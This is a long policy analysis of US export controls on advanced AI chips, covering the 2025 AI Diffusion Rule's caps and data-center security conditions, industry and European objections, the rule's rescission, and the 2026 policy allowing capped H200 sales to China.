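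The rules on ties to D:5 countries went beyond ownership. An approved company, its parent and its subsidiaries could have no links, including joint research, to the foreign military and military-intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict. These companies had to report every joint venture with a company from a D:5 country and obey US limits on investing in Chinese technology, even if they were not American. The rules would exclude a company with open Chinese backing but would work less well against an investor hidden behind a shell company in a third country, because BIS would first have to identify the investor.

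Customer screening was looser than the other conditions. Operators had to make sure that nobody used the chips for the armed forces or intelligence services of D:5 countries, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. They also needed BIS's permission to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations if the customer was a company from outside the allied group or the data center was outside it. They did not need this permission for smaller training runs or to rent out chips for running models.

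Training runs below 10²⁶ operations could still be large. If an H100 achieves 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company could have rented 10,000 of these chips for six months and stayed well within this particular limit.

BIS would also have known less about customers than under the October program. Only national operators had to submit customer lists, which exempted the large American cloud companies because they would have applied for universal status. The January version also dropped the requirement to describe how customers were using the computing power.

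### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for this kind of security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND researchers compiled a list of ways to steal model weights and asked 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies how feasible each method would be for attackers with different resources.

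| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
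| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The feasibility scores behind the scale are rough averages of expert opinion, and some of the experts disagreed strongly. The levels are therefore more useful as a shared vocabulary than as a measurement.

BIS did not name a target security level. Its rule on narrow interfaces resembles a RAND level 3 measure, and the insider-threat program also fits that level. Building to a standard for intelligence facilities goes somewhat further. A site that met every requirement would probably have been at level 3, with some features of level 4. That would not have been enough against the attacker BIS worried about most, because defending against a determined operation by Chinese intelligence requires level 4 or 5.

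The scale also covers much less than Supplement No. 10. RAND considered only the theft of model weights, not the misuse of a model through a legitimate account. A data center could therefore reach level 5 and still rent its chips to a forbidden customer.

In 2024 RAND judged that adequate security might require far more investment than companies were on course to make. Evidence from 2025 suggests that leading American companies were then at about level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened the protection of its model weights, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and left the most sophisticated state attackers out of scope. A month earlier, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that leading US data centers were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. A foreign operator following a security checklist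 is unlikely to be better protected than these American companies.

### Safeguard plans for supercomputers

The United States had attached conditions to exported computers before. In the 1980s and 1990s, it worried that foreign buyers would use American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. Buyers in sensitive countries often had to accept a safeguard plan before the government would license the sale. In the late 1980s, for example, India bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting under such conditions. The United States had refused to sell India the more powerful model it first asked for, so the sale combined a security condition with a limit on performance.

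A safeguard plan could restrict who had access to the machine and require the buyer to log the programs run on it. The buyer might also have to accept inspections at short notice or let Americans monitor the machine remotely. As written, these conditions were stricter than anything in Supplement No. 10, because inspectors could look at the work the machine was doing.

In its 1998 report *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined how officials checked these plans. Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

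The auditors also examined the visits that US officials made after computers were delivered. Officials could confirm where a computer was but not how the buyer was using it, and some governments, including China's, had not allowed visits. Congress had passed a law in 1997 requiring a visit for every computer above a certain speed that went to any of about fifty countries. More visits would help officials find missing computers, but would not help them detect weapons calculations on computers that were in the right place.

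Supplement No. 10 improved on this by requiring an outside assessor to certify the site each year. But the assessor was required to check security controls, not the customers' work. That work is also harder to check than it was in the 1990s, when a supercomputer might have served one institute. A cloud data center can have thousands of customers, many of whom expect the operator not to look at their data.

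### Growth at an approved site

Security conditions alone do not limit how many chips an operator accumulates. For example, a company could win approval for a site with 10,000 H100s and, three years later, have 200,000 in the same buildings while still meeting every condition. It could then train much larger models than it could when it won approval.

The October 2024 program would not have required this company to seek approval again. BIS addressed this three months later by giving approved operators numerical allocations, which suggests that it did not trust security conditions alone to control the size of clusters. Supplement No. 10 did forbid training the most advanced models outside the allied group without permission. But that was a promise about how the chips would be used, and an operator or its government could break it at any time after the chips were installed.

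Supporters of site approval reply that the government keeps control after the first decision. Under the January 2025 version, a universal operator had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center, and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. BIS could then demand a license or add conditions. A national operator needed a new approval for each country, and could lose its status if either government ended the agreement behind it. The threat of removal also gives operators some reason to comply, because chips improve so quickly that an operator without new supplies would soon fall behind.

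The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has shown that it is willing to withdraw approvals. In December 2024, its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed companies from the older part of the program and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the approvals of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, although both companies are from South Korea, a US ally.

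However, withdrawal stops future shipments but does not remove chips already delivered. The review of expansion applied to new sites but not to extra racks in an approved building. An operator that received a large shipment in early January might not have had to report it until mid-July. To stop growth at an existing site, the committee would have had to notice it in those reports and then vote by majority to remove an operator that had broken no rule.

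## The proposal to drop the caps and keep the security standards

BIS used caps in the AI Diffusion Rule to limit how large approved sites could grow. In February 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of AI chips, asked the new Trump administration to remove the caps and keep the rule's security conditions, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, so the administration had about three months to decide.

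### Microsoft's argument

Smith thought the standards for data centers would keep chips away from operators who could not protect them, and so reduce diversion to China. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough staff and money to approve companies quickly and catch smugglers. But he objected to the limits on how much American companies could build in middle-group countries such as Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates.

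Smith argued that a company that depends on a cloud service needs to know it can buy more computing power later. A company in a capped country could not be sure of this, so it would look for another supplier, and Smith thought it would end up with a Chinese one. He expected Chinese AI technology to then spread as Chinese 5G telecommunications equipment had a decade earlier. He also argued that the caps would reduce American exports of ordinary goods as well as chips. Microsoft, for example, was buying electrical generators made in Indiana for a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland.

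Microsoft's own figures suggest that the caps would not have stopped this expansion. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. As an approved American operator, it could have placed up to 7 percent of its computing power in Poland. If computing power is proportional to spending, that would be $5.6 billion, eight times the cost of the Polish project. The 25 percent limit on computing power outside the allied group might have constrained Microsoft sooner if it had built heavily in India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia at once.

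But customers can lose confidence well before a supplier reaches its limit. A bank in Warsaw could not see how much of Microsoft's allowance remained, or know whether a later administration would change the percentages. It would still have had alternatives to a Chinese supplier, such as renting computing power in Germany, where there was no cap. Smith had anticipated this objection, arguing that services respond faster from a nearby data center. That speed matters for some applications, but much less for training a model.

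Smith did not explain what would happen to buyers without approved status. The country cap limited how many chips BIS would license to them without requiring the full security standards. If BIS removed the cap and changed nothing else, these buyers could buy any number of chips under weaker conditions. If BIS made all buyers meet the standards, a university ordering 2,000 H100s would need round-the-clock security and a yearly outside assessment. Smith praised the rule for preventing shipments to organizations that fall short of the standards, so he probably meant that all buyers should have to meet them.

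That version would have suited Microsoft. Harithas notes that large cloud companies had already done much of the necessary security and compliance work. Local competitors would have had more left to do, and many would have had to replace Chinese networking equipment they had bought because it was cheap.

### Could Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

Smith's prediction requires Chinese companies to have AI chips to sell abroad, but in early 2025 they had few. Harithas judged that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity, and could not replace it in the short term. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, similarly reported that only about 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips came out of the factory free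 of defects, and that the newer 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

The speed of a single chip was a smaller obstacle. Anthropic lists the 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 12,480, about four-fifths of an H100's. A buyer could make up the difference by ordering about 27 percent more chips, if Huawei could supply them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that he expected most or all of them to go to Chinese companies. Even if all 200,000 had been 910Cs and Huawei had exported every one, they would have totaled 2.5 billion TPP, or just over three country caps for a middle group of more than a hundred countries.

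Chinese companies were also still ordering millions of American chips. Anthropic cites press reports that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, and that Chinese firms ordered another 1.3 million before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. Their H200 orders for 2026 were even larger. These orders suggest that Chinese factories were not meeting domestic demand, although some buyers may have chosen Nvidia because they preferred its software. The Chinese government could also export some chips for diplomatic reasons while its own companies did not have enough.

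Malaysia briefly seemed to be an example of this. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware by 2026, but the government withdrew the statement a day later.

This evidence counts against Smith's claim for 2025 and, less directly, for 2026. It is of little use for judging the longer period he had in mind, because Chinese factories may improve. BIS never enforced the caps, so no one could observe how buyers would respond to them.

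Buyers could also have moved away from American suppliers without choosing Chinese chips. Harithas thought some middle-group countries might work together on a less advanced AI industry of their own to depend less on Washington. He also expected them to use open models more, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers publish many open models, so China could gain influence this way even if the models ran on Nvidia hardware.

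### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia opposed the whole rule. In a January 2025 statement, its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, said the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. He argued that the United States had gained its lead by letting companies compete, and that the government should not decide how they design and sell mainstream computers. He did not distinguish between caps and security conditions, both of which can reduce a chip company's sales.

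Finkle also said the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers. This was largely misleading for buyers in the middle group. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS kept an existing license exception for advanced chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centers. Finkle's complaint that officials had drafted the rule in secret is harder to settle, because officials can consult widely without showing anyone the text. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had taken pains to consult industry and Congress, Export Compliance Daily reports, and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said agencies had considered companies' views over eight months.

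Anthropic took the opposite position in its submission of April 29, 2025. It asked the administration to keep the rule, including the caps, and to make it stricter in some respects. The rule let a buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year, worth roughly $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic wanted BIS to lower that allowance. It proposed no new figure and suggested that the four departments that review data center operators set the number.

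Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of the submission, warned that smugglers could make several purchases just under this limit. Because the limit applied to a whole corporate group, a smuggler would have needed several companies with no visible connection. This is possible, since Anthropic also describes Chinese firms rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries.

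Some of Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was weaker than it looked. The company cited a South Korean case involving 53,000 chips worth $12 million, but that is about $226 each, far too cheap for advanced AI chips. A Singapore case was more relevant. Prosecutors there alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply Nvidia chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

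Anthropic suggested that countries with strong security and export controls could move to a less restricted group or sign agreements with the United States in return for more chips. Countries with a high risk of smuggling could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies only if they signed such an agreement. They would have to align their export controls with US ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

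The two companies disagreed most clearly about whether building data centers abroad helps or harms building them at home. Anthropic argued that chips and power equipment were too scarce for companies to build in both places in the near term, and that foreign governments would attract data centers with subsidies and cheap energy. It wanted caps abroad and minimum shares at home to keep construction in the United States. Smith said Microsoft's ability to keep investing, including in the United States, depended partly on selling services abroad.

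Microsoft and Anthropic can both be right, over different periods. If Nvidia can make only a fixed number of chips this year, each one that goes to Malaysia is unavailable in Texas. Over several years, foreign revenue can pay for more chips and data centers in both places. Each company's position also suited its business. Microsoft earns money from data centers around the world, and Anthropic needed large amounts of computing power at a time when, by its own account, supply was limiting American developers.

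### Objections from Europe

The rule put ten members of the European Union in the allied group and seventeen in the middle group. On the day the White House announced the rule, two members of the European Commission objected in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They argued that unlimited sales to the EU were in America's economic and security interest, since the two sides already cooperated closely on security. They offered to work on a secure supply chain but did not say what security conditions they would accept in return for removing the caps.

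According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament also objected that the division threatened the single market and the EU's common approach to AI. For example, a German company building a large data center could order any number of chips for Munich without a license, but would need a license or approved status to build in Wrocław. A Polish company could not order chips for Munich on the same terms, because its headquarters are in Poland.

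Poland protested most visibly. Its foreign ministry raised the matter with the US ambassador on January 15, and the American side promised further talks, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). In statements translated by Small Wars Journal, President Andrzej Duda said that Washington had placed Poland among countries it trusted less and that this would harm the country, and Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski wanted the United States to treat all EU countries equally.

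The cap itself would have had little immediate effect. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, said Poland was using less than 10 percent of its limit and that AI development there would not suffer in 2025 or 2026. If use doubled every year from 10 percent, Poland would pass the limit after a little more than three years, just beyond the period the cap covered. The government had recently announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI. At Harithas's price of about $25,000 per H100, all of it would have bought fewer than 10,000 chips, less than a fifth of the cap.

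Standerski and others worried about later years. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that middle-group countries should give up hope of building superintelligence themselves. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025), industry experts also warned that such countries might turn to Chinese suppliers, an argument Smith made a few weeks later. Polskie Radio also reported that Standerski feared the rule would affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe too. An investor choosing a site for the next ten years may care more about whether Washington trusts the country than about a quota the country will not use up until 2028.

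### Why BIS wanted both

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the caps and the security conditions different purposes. In its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The caps and minimum shares served this aim. BIS added the security conditions to protect stored model weights and reduce the diversion of chips.

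The caps also gave operators a reason to accept the conditions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how BIS gained this leverage by restricting exports to the whole world and then offering exemptions to companies that agreed to track and report their chips. Without the caps, BIS would have needed another way to make operators accept the conditions, such as refusing them licenses. Rhodium also thought some of the caps and ratios made little commercial sense and might soon be out of date.

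### A comparison with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the two instruments differ. Suppose American companies export 100,000 chips a year to a group of countries, and smugglers divert 10 percent of them to China. The government can cap exports at 50,000, impose security conditions that cut the diversion rate to 5 percent, or do both. The table shows the results, first with this demand and then with twice as much.

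| Policy | Diverted, demand of 100,000 | Lawful use | Diverted, demand of 200,000 | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Cap of 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Conditions | 5,000 | 95,000 | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| Both | 2,500 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 |

At the original level of demand, the cap and the conditions each reduce diversion to 5,000 chips, but the conditions leave more than twice as many chips in lawful use as the cap does, which favors Smith's proposal. When demand doubles, diversion returns to 10,000 chips under the conditions but stays at 5,000 under the cap. To keep diversion at 5,000 with conditions alone, the government would have to halve the diversion rate again, to 2.5 percent.

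The cap also keeps chips from lawful buyers, and how many they lose for each chip kept from smugglers depends on how common smuggling is. In the first case, the cap keeps 5,000 chips from smugglers and 45,000 from lawful buyers, a ratio of nine lawful chips to each smuggled one. The ratio would be 99 to one if smugglers took only 1 percent of the chips, and one to one if they took half. As a defense against smuggling, a cap therefore makes more sense in a country where smuggling is common than in Switzerland.

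The calculation assumes that smugglers take the same percentage however many chips there are, and this may well be wrong. If Chinese buyers want 10,000 chips and will pay more than anyone else, they still get 10,000 under the cap. That is now 20 percent of the total, and lawful buyers are left with 40,000. In that case the cap has not reduced smuggling, and it may have made smuggling more profitable, since buyers pay more when chips are scarce.

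Harithas's account of the rule suggests the opposite. If smugglers mostly get chips that lawful owners do not need, a cap may remove this surplus. Lawful buyers in the example want 90,000 chips, so with only 50,000 available they might keep every one, and diversion could fall well below 5,000. The outcome depends on whether lawful users or smugglers will pay more.

The effect of security conditions can also change with quantity. BIS has limited staff, so if the number of sites doubles, it can inspect each one half as often. If the diversion rate then rose from 5 to 7.5 percent, smugglers would take 15,000 of the 200,000 chips. Microsoft and Anthropic both asked for more enforcement resources. On the other hand, officials may find it easier to watch 100,000 chips on one campus than the same number spread over sixty small orders.

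Small orders would also have weakened the cap, because they did not count toward it. If 30 buyers each used the full yearly allowance, their 51,000 chips would raise diversion in the example from 5,000 to 10,100. For this reason, Anthropic's proposal to lower the allowance makes sense even to someone who doubts the rest of its argument.

The example does not cover stolen model weights. A thief needs only one copy, so halving the number of chips abroad does not halve the danger. The danger depends much more on security at the sites that store the weights.

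### What only a cap can do

Smith has a reasonable case if the aim is to stop theft and diversion. Good security conditions can reduce both without turning away honest buyers, provided the government can enforce them as exports grow. His case is much weaker if the government also wants to limit how much computing power other countries hold lawfully. In the example with doubled demand, security conditions leave 190,000 chips in lawful use abroad. Smith would welcome those exports, but officials who wanted frontier training to stay in allied countries would see them as a failure.

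Smith proposed keeping the restrictions on how customers use AI, presumably including the requirement to get permission for the largest training runs, but a promise to follow them is easy to break once the chips are installed. He also said that the solid majority of Microsoft's computing power would stay in the United States, but Microsoft could change this plan, and it did not cover foreign operators with their own chips.

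Limiting lawful capacity provokes political opposition that limiting smuggling does not. Harithas argues that forbidding a country to try to lead in AI is different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. Poland's government objected to a cap it was nowhere near reaching, which fits this account.

### The decision of May 2025

In January 2025, Gibson Dunn expected the new administration to keep much of the rule, because the security concerns behind it had not changed. Morrison Foerster reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead announced on May 13, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. BIS was still accepting comments on the rule, which were due by May 15.

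BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The diplomatic objection matches the complaints from Warsaw and Brussels, and is more about how the rule grouped countries than about the security of data centers. The objection about burdens could apply equally to the security standards that Smith wanted to keep.

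BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement. In one, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary license. This addressed Smith's worry about Chinese suppliers differently, by making their chips legally risky to use. In another, BIS explained that sellers and cloud companies might need a license if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The last listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

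The guidance covered how companies could avoid breaking existing rules, but it did not replace the security standards. The caps and the standards lapsed together, so the administration did not adopt Smith's proposal. The 2022 and 2023 controls still applied, and they let BIS attach conditions to individual licenses for countries such as Saudi Arabia. But an ordinary buyer in Warsaw again needed no license, and so faced neither a cap nor the security standards.

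The idea of selling freely to buyers who meet conditions still had supporters. Three days after the announcement, Burnham (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, proposed a version with broader conditions. Customers would have to adopt measures such as screening foreign investment, protecting research and matching US export controls, and their foreign policy would have to fit American interests. Those that complied could buy as many chips as they liked. Only a government can take several of these measures, so a country's policies might still prevent a well-guarded data center there from buying chips.

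In March 2026, after press reports that the Commerce Department was preparing new worldwide controls, the department said it would not return to the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

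## Sales to China capped at a share of US sales

The Commerce Department already had a separate cap on chip sales to China in force when it ruled out a return to the AI Diffusion Rule in March 2026. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.

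### From application to shipment

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 is well below both limits. The shipment must also go from the United States to a user in China or Macau. If Nvidia applied to send H200s straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

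The seller tells BIS how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers in the United States, lists the chip's specifications, and explains any changes to them since launch. It certifies that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips. An H200 sale that delayed an American order for newer Blackwell chips would break this condition. The seller also certifies that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US users.

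The seller must then collect information from the Chinese buyer, including details of its physical security, its procedures for checking customers, and a list of everyone in China and seven other countries, such as Russia and Iran, who will use the chips remotely. Armed forces, intelligence services and weapons programs may not use the chips, either on site or over a network. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to give banned users remote access to models trained on the chips. It may not share those models' weights with anyone not named in the license unless BIS agrees.

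BIS and the other departments can still refuse an application that meets every condition. If they approve it, an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and it checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated, but it does not check anything about the buyer.

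### How the 50 percent cap works

For each chip model, the regulation caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP shipped for use in the United States. BIS counts US shipments from the day the chip first went to commercial customers until the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting TPP gives the same result as counting chips.

Suppose American customers have received 1 million H200s when Nvidia first applies, and Nvidia then ships 200,000 to China. American customers buy another 100,000 over the following year and then stop.

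| Time of application | US shipments since launch | Cap for China | Already shipped to China | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| One year later | 1,100,000 | 550,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| After China has received 550,000 | 1,100,000 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 0 |

The first cap of 500,000 H200s is about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the combined amount that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed ordinary licensed buyers in India or Poland to purchase over three years.

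BIS did not explain how to count when several companies export the same chip. Each applicant supplies its own evidence, and BIS did not assign anyone to add up the totals. This could matter because companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers can apply for licenses too. Suppose a server maker sold 300,000 of the million H200s sold in the US. If Nvidia counted all one million and the server maker also counted its 300,000, Nvidia could claim 500,000 chips for China and the server maker 150,000, which together equal 65 percent of US sales. The regulation's wording better fits a single total for all exporters, but a server maker would not normally know how many chips Nvidia had shipped. BIS could add up the exports from its own records, since every lawful shipment needs a license.

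The government can also easily lift the cap. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, notes that the administration can approve exports above the cap or change the rule at any time.

A cap based on all past sales is especially loose for an old chip. The H200 went on sale in 2024, and American buyers began moving to newer chips in early 2025. Their earlier purchases still count, so Nvidia could use its whole Chinese allowance without selling another H200 in the US. If BIS counted only each year's sales and American customers bought 50,000 H200s in 2026, that year's limit would be 25,000. The existing cap can never fall, because chips that American owners retire stay in the count.

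Over several years, the cap could limit China more. CNAS points out that American computing power has historically tripled every year, so a fixed number of H200s would make up a shrinking share of it. This effect depends on the government not extending the policy to newer chips.

### Estimates of the cap

Outside analysts have had to estimate how many H200s American customers bought. CNAS started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million sales by the end of 2025 for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and counted 2 million of these as H200s. It assumed that 85 percent went to American buyers, because the United States had about that share of the world's computing power outside China in early 2025. Half of the resulting 1.7 million sales gives a cap of 850,000 H200s. Including AMD's MI325X raises the cap to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. The American share of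 H200 sales could differ from its share of all computing power, and an error of ten percentage points would change the H200 cap by 100,000 chips.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire counted all 2 million H200s as American sales and so estimated the cap at about 1 million. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), took its estimate of 900,000 from CNAS. IAPS expected the cap to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off, whereas CNAS expected little growth.

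The cap's effect on China depends on how many chips China's own factories can make. CNAS averaged two forecasts to estimate output equivalent to 390,000 H200s in 2026. McGuire's figures imply about 400,000. IAPS used a range of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper equivalents a year from the Institute for Progress, another Washington research group.

| Estimate | US sales assumed | Cap for China | Compared with Chinese production |
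|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.8 million H200 equivalents | 890,000 | More than twice the 2026 total |
| McGuire | 2 million H200s | 1 million | 2.5 times the 2026 total |
| IAPS | Based on CNAS | 900,000, then rising | About two years of output |

Based on IAPS's range, 900,000 chips would equal one and a half to four years of Chinese production. Chinese factories could also make many more chips than CNAS expected if they overcame their shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor.

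The H100 is also below both performance limits. McGuire thought it could add 1 million chips, and CNAS put the total for all eligible chips at the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. But CNAS and IAPS expected the government to approve only the H200 and MI325X, the two eligible chips covered by a new tariff.

McGuire was more worried about what would happen if BIS applied the same formula to newer chips. He calculated that if US sales of the GB300 were 5 million, China could buy 2.5 million, enough to increase the computing power it installs in 2027 by more than 1,000 percent. At 54,000 TPP per chip, that would be equivalent to about 8.5 million H200s, although much of the difference comes from the GB300's 4-bit speed. The cap would still be half of US sales, as it is for the H200, but Americans are buying far more computing power than they were in 2024. BIS would first have to raise the performance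 limit, since the GB300's TPP is more than twice the maximum.

### The 25 percent tariff

The US government takes its share of the revenue through a tariff. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported advanced AI chips that are not for the US technology supply chain, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but H200s bound for China must first pass through an American laboratory, so they incur the tariff when they enter the United States.

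CNAS suggests that routing the chips through the United States may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. IAPS thinks a court might reject the arrangement, but Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue because they benefit from the sales. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip and a tariff of $7,500 on each.

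The government had made a more direct arrangement in 2025. After it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July, the company agreed to give the government a share of its revenue from AI chips sold in China. Pravda.Ru's *Nvidia financial forecast excludes China Hopper revenue after government policy change* puts that share at 15 percent. The payment looks more like an export tax than the later tariff, because it came from sales abroad and did not depend on anything entering the United States.

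### The argument for selling

The administration expected the sales to help the American chip industry. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump said they would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and that Kessler, the head of BIS, said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The administration also believed that earlier restrictions had helped Chinese competitors, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

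*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, argues that China wants its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse, so an American ban gives Chinese chipmakers the protected market Beijing wants for them. It also argues that the United States would keep a clear advantage if it sold the H200, because Nvidia has since released Blackwell chips and planned another generation for 2026.

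Beijing restricted H200 imports in 2026 after the United States allowed them, which supports the first part of this argument but also weakens the case for selling. If China will not let its companies depend on Nvidia, permission to sell does little to keep them using American technology. Newer chips do have an advantage, but buyers can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them. CNAS calculated that the cap would allow nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in use worldwide at the end of 2025.

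### Can the conditions be enforced in China?

Critics mainly object that BIS cannot check what a Chinese buyer does with the chips. CNAS argues that a company can easily move the chips to someone else in China, or rent them to the military over a network. BIS relies on companies like Alibaba to screen and report such customers, but Chinese law requires those companies to help the security services. Even an honest company might not know whom it is dealing with. CNAS cites research showing that Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to buy nearly 3 million chips from TSMC.

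IAPS adds that BIS has little leverage after delivery. Nvidia's H200 has no remote off switch, and a customer that has bought several hundred thousand chips at once may not fear losing the right to buy more. BIS would have more leverage if it approved smaller batches and checked each one before approving the next. But BIS would still need to detect violations, and IAPS doubts it could tell if someone copied model weights over a Chinese network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also judges the conditions hard to audit and enforce.

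Promises about American supply raise a different problem, because chipmakers and factories hold the information BIS needs. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, had sold all its output through 2026. CNAS and McGuire doubt that a seller could honestly certify that H200s for China would not reduce supply to American buyers. McGuire concludes that BIS would have to block most sales if it applied the rule strictly, and that a looser reading would leave the original security concerns unaddressed.

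The first approvals gave critics more evidence. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* recounts that The New York Times visited the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. The property managers had no record of the company, and two analysts thought it might be a front. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every one of their applications, including Nvidia's request to sell 40,800 H200s to a company whose parent group also owns a maker of parts for Chinese missiles. This suggests that some sellers' checks were weak, which matters because BIS relies on sellers for much of its information, but it doesn't prove that anyone misused the chips.

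### Licenses granted in 2026

These applications became public on November 19, 2026, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 11, 2026. BIS had approved 879,868, according to Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Mathur and RedState give figures for some of the largest buyers, including their subsidiaries:

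| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

BIS set no per-customer limit in the January rule. But 75,000 appears six times in the table, so BIS or the sellers may have used it as a ceiling on each supplier's sales to one buyer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company.

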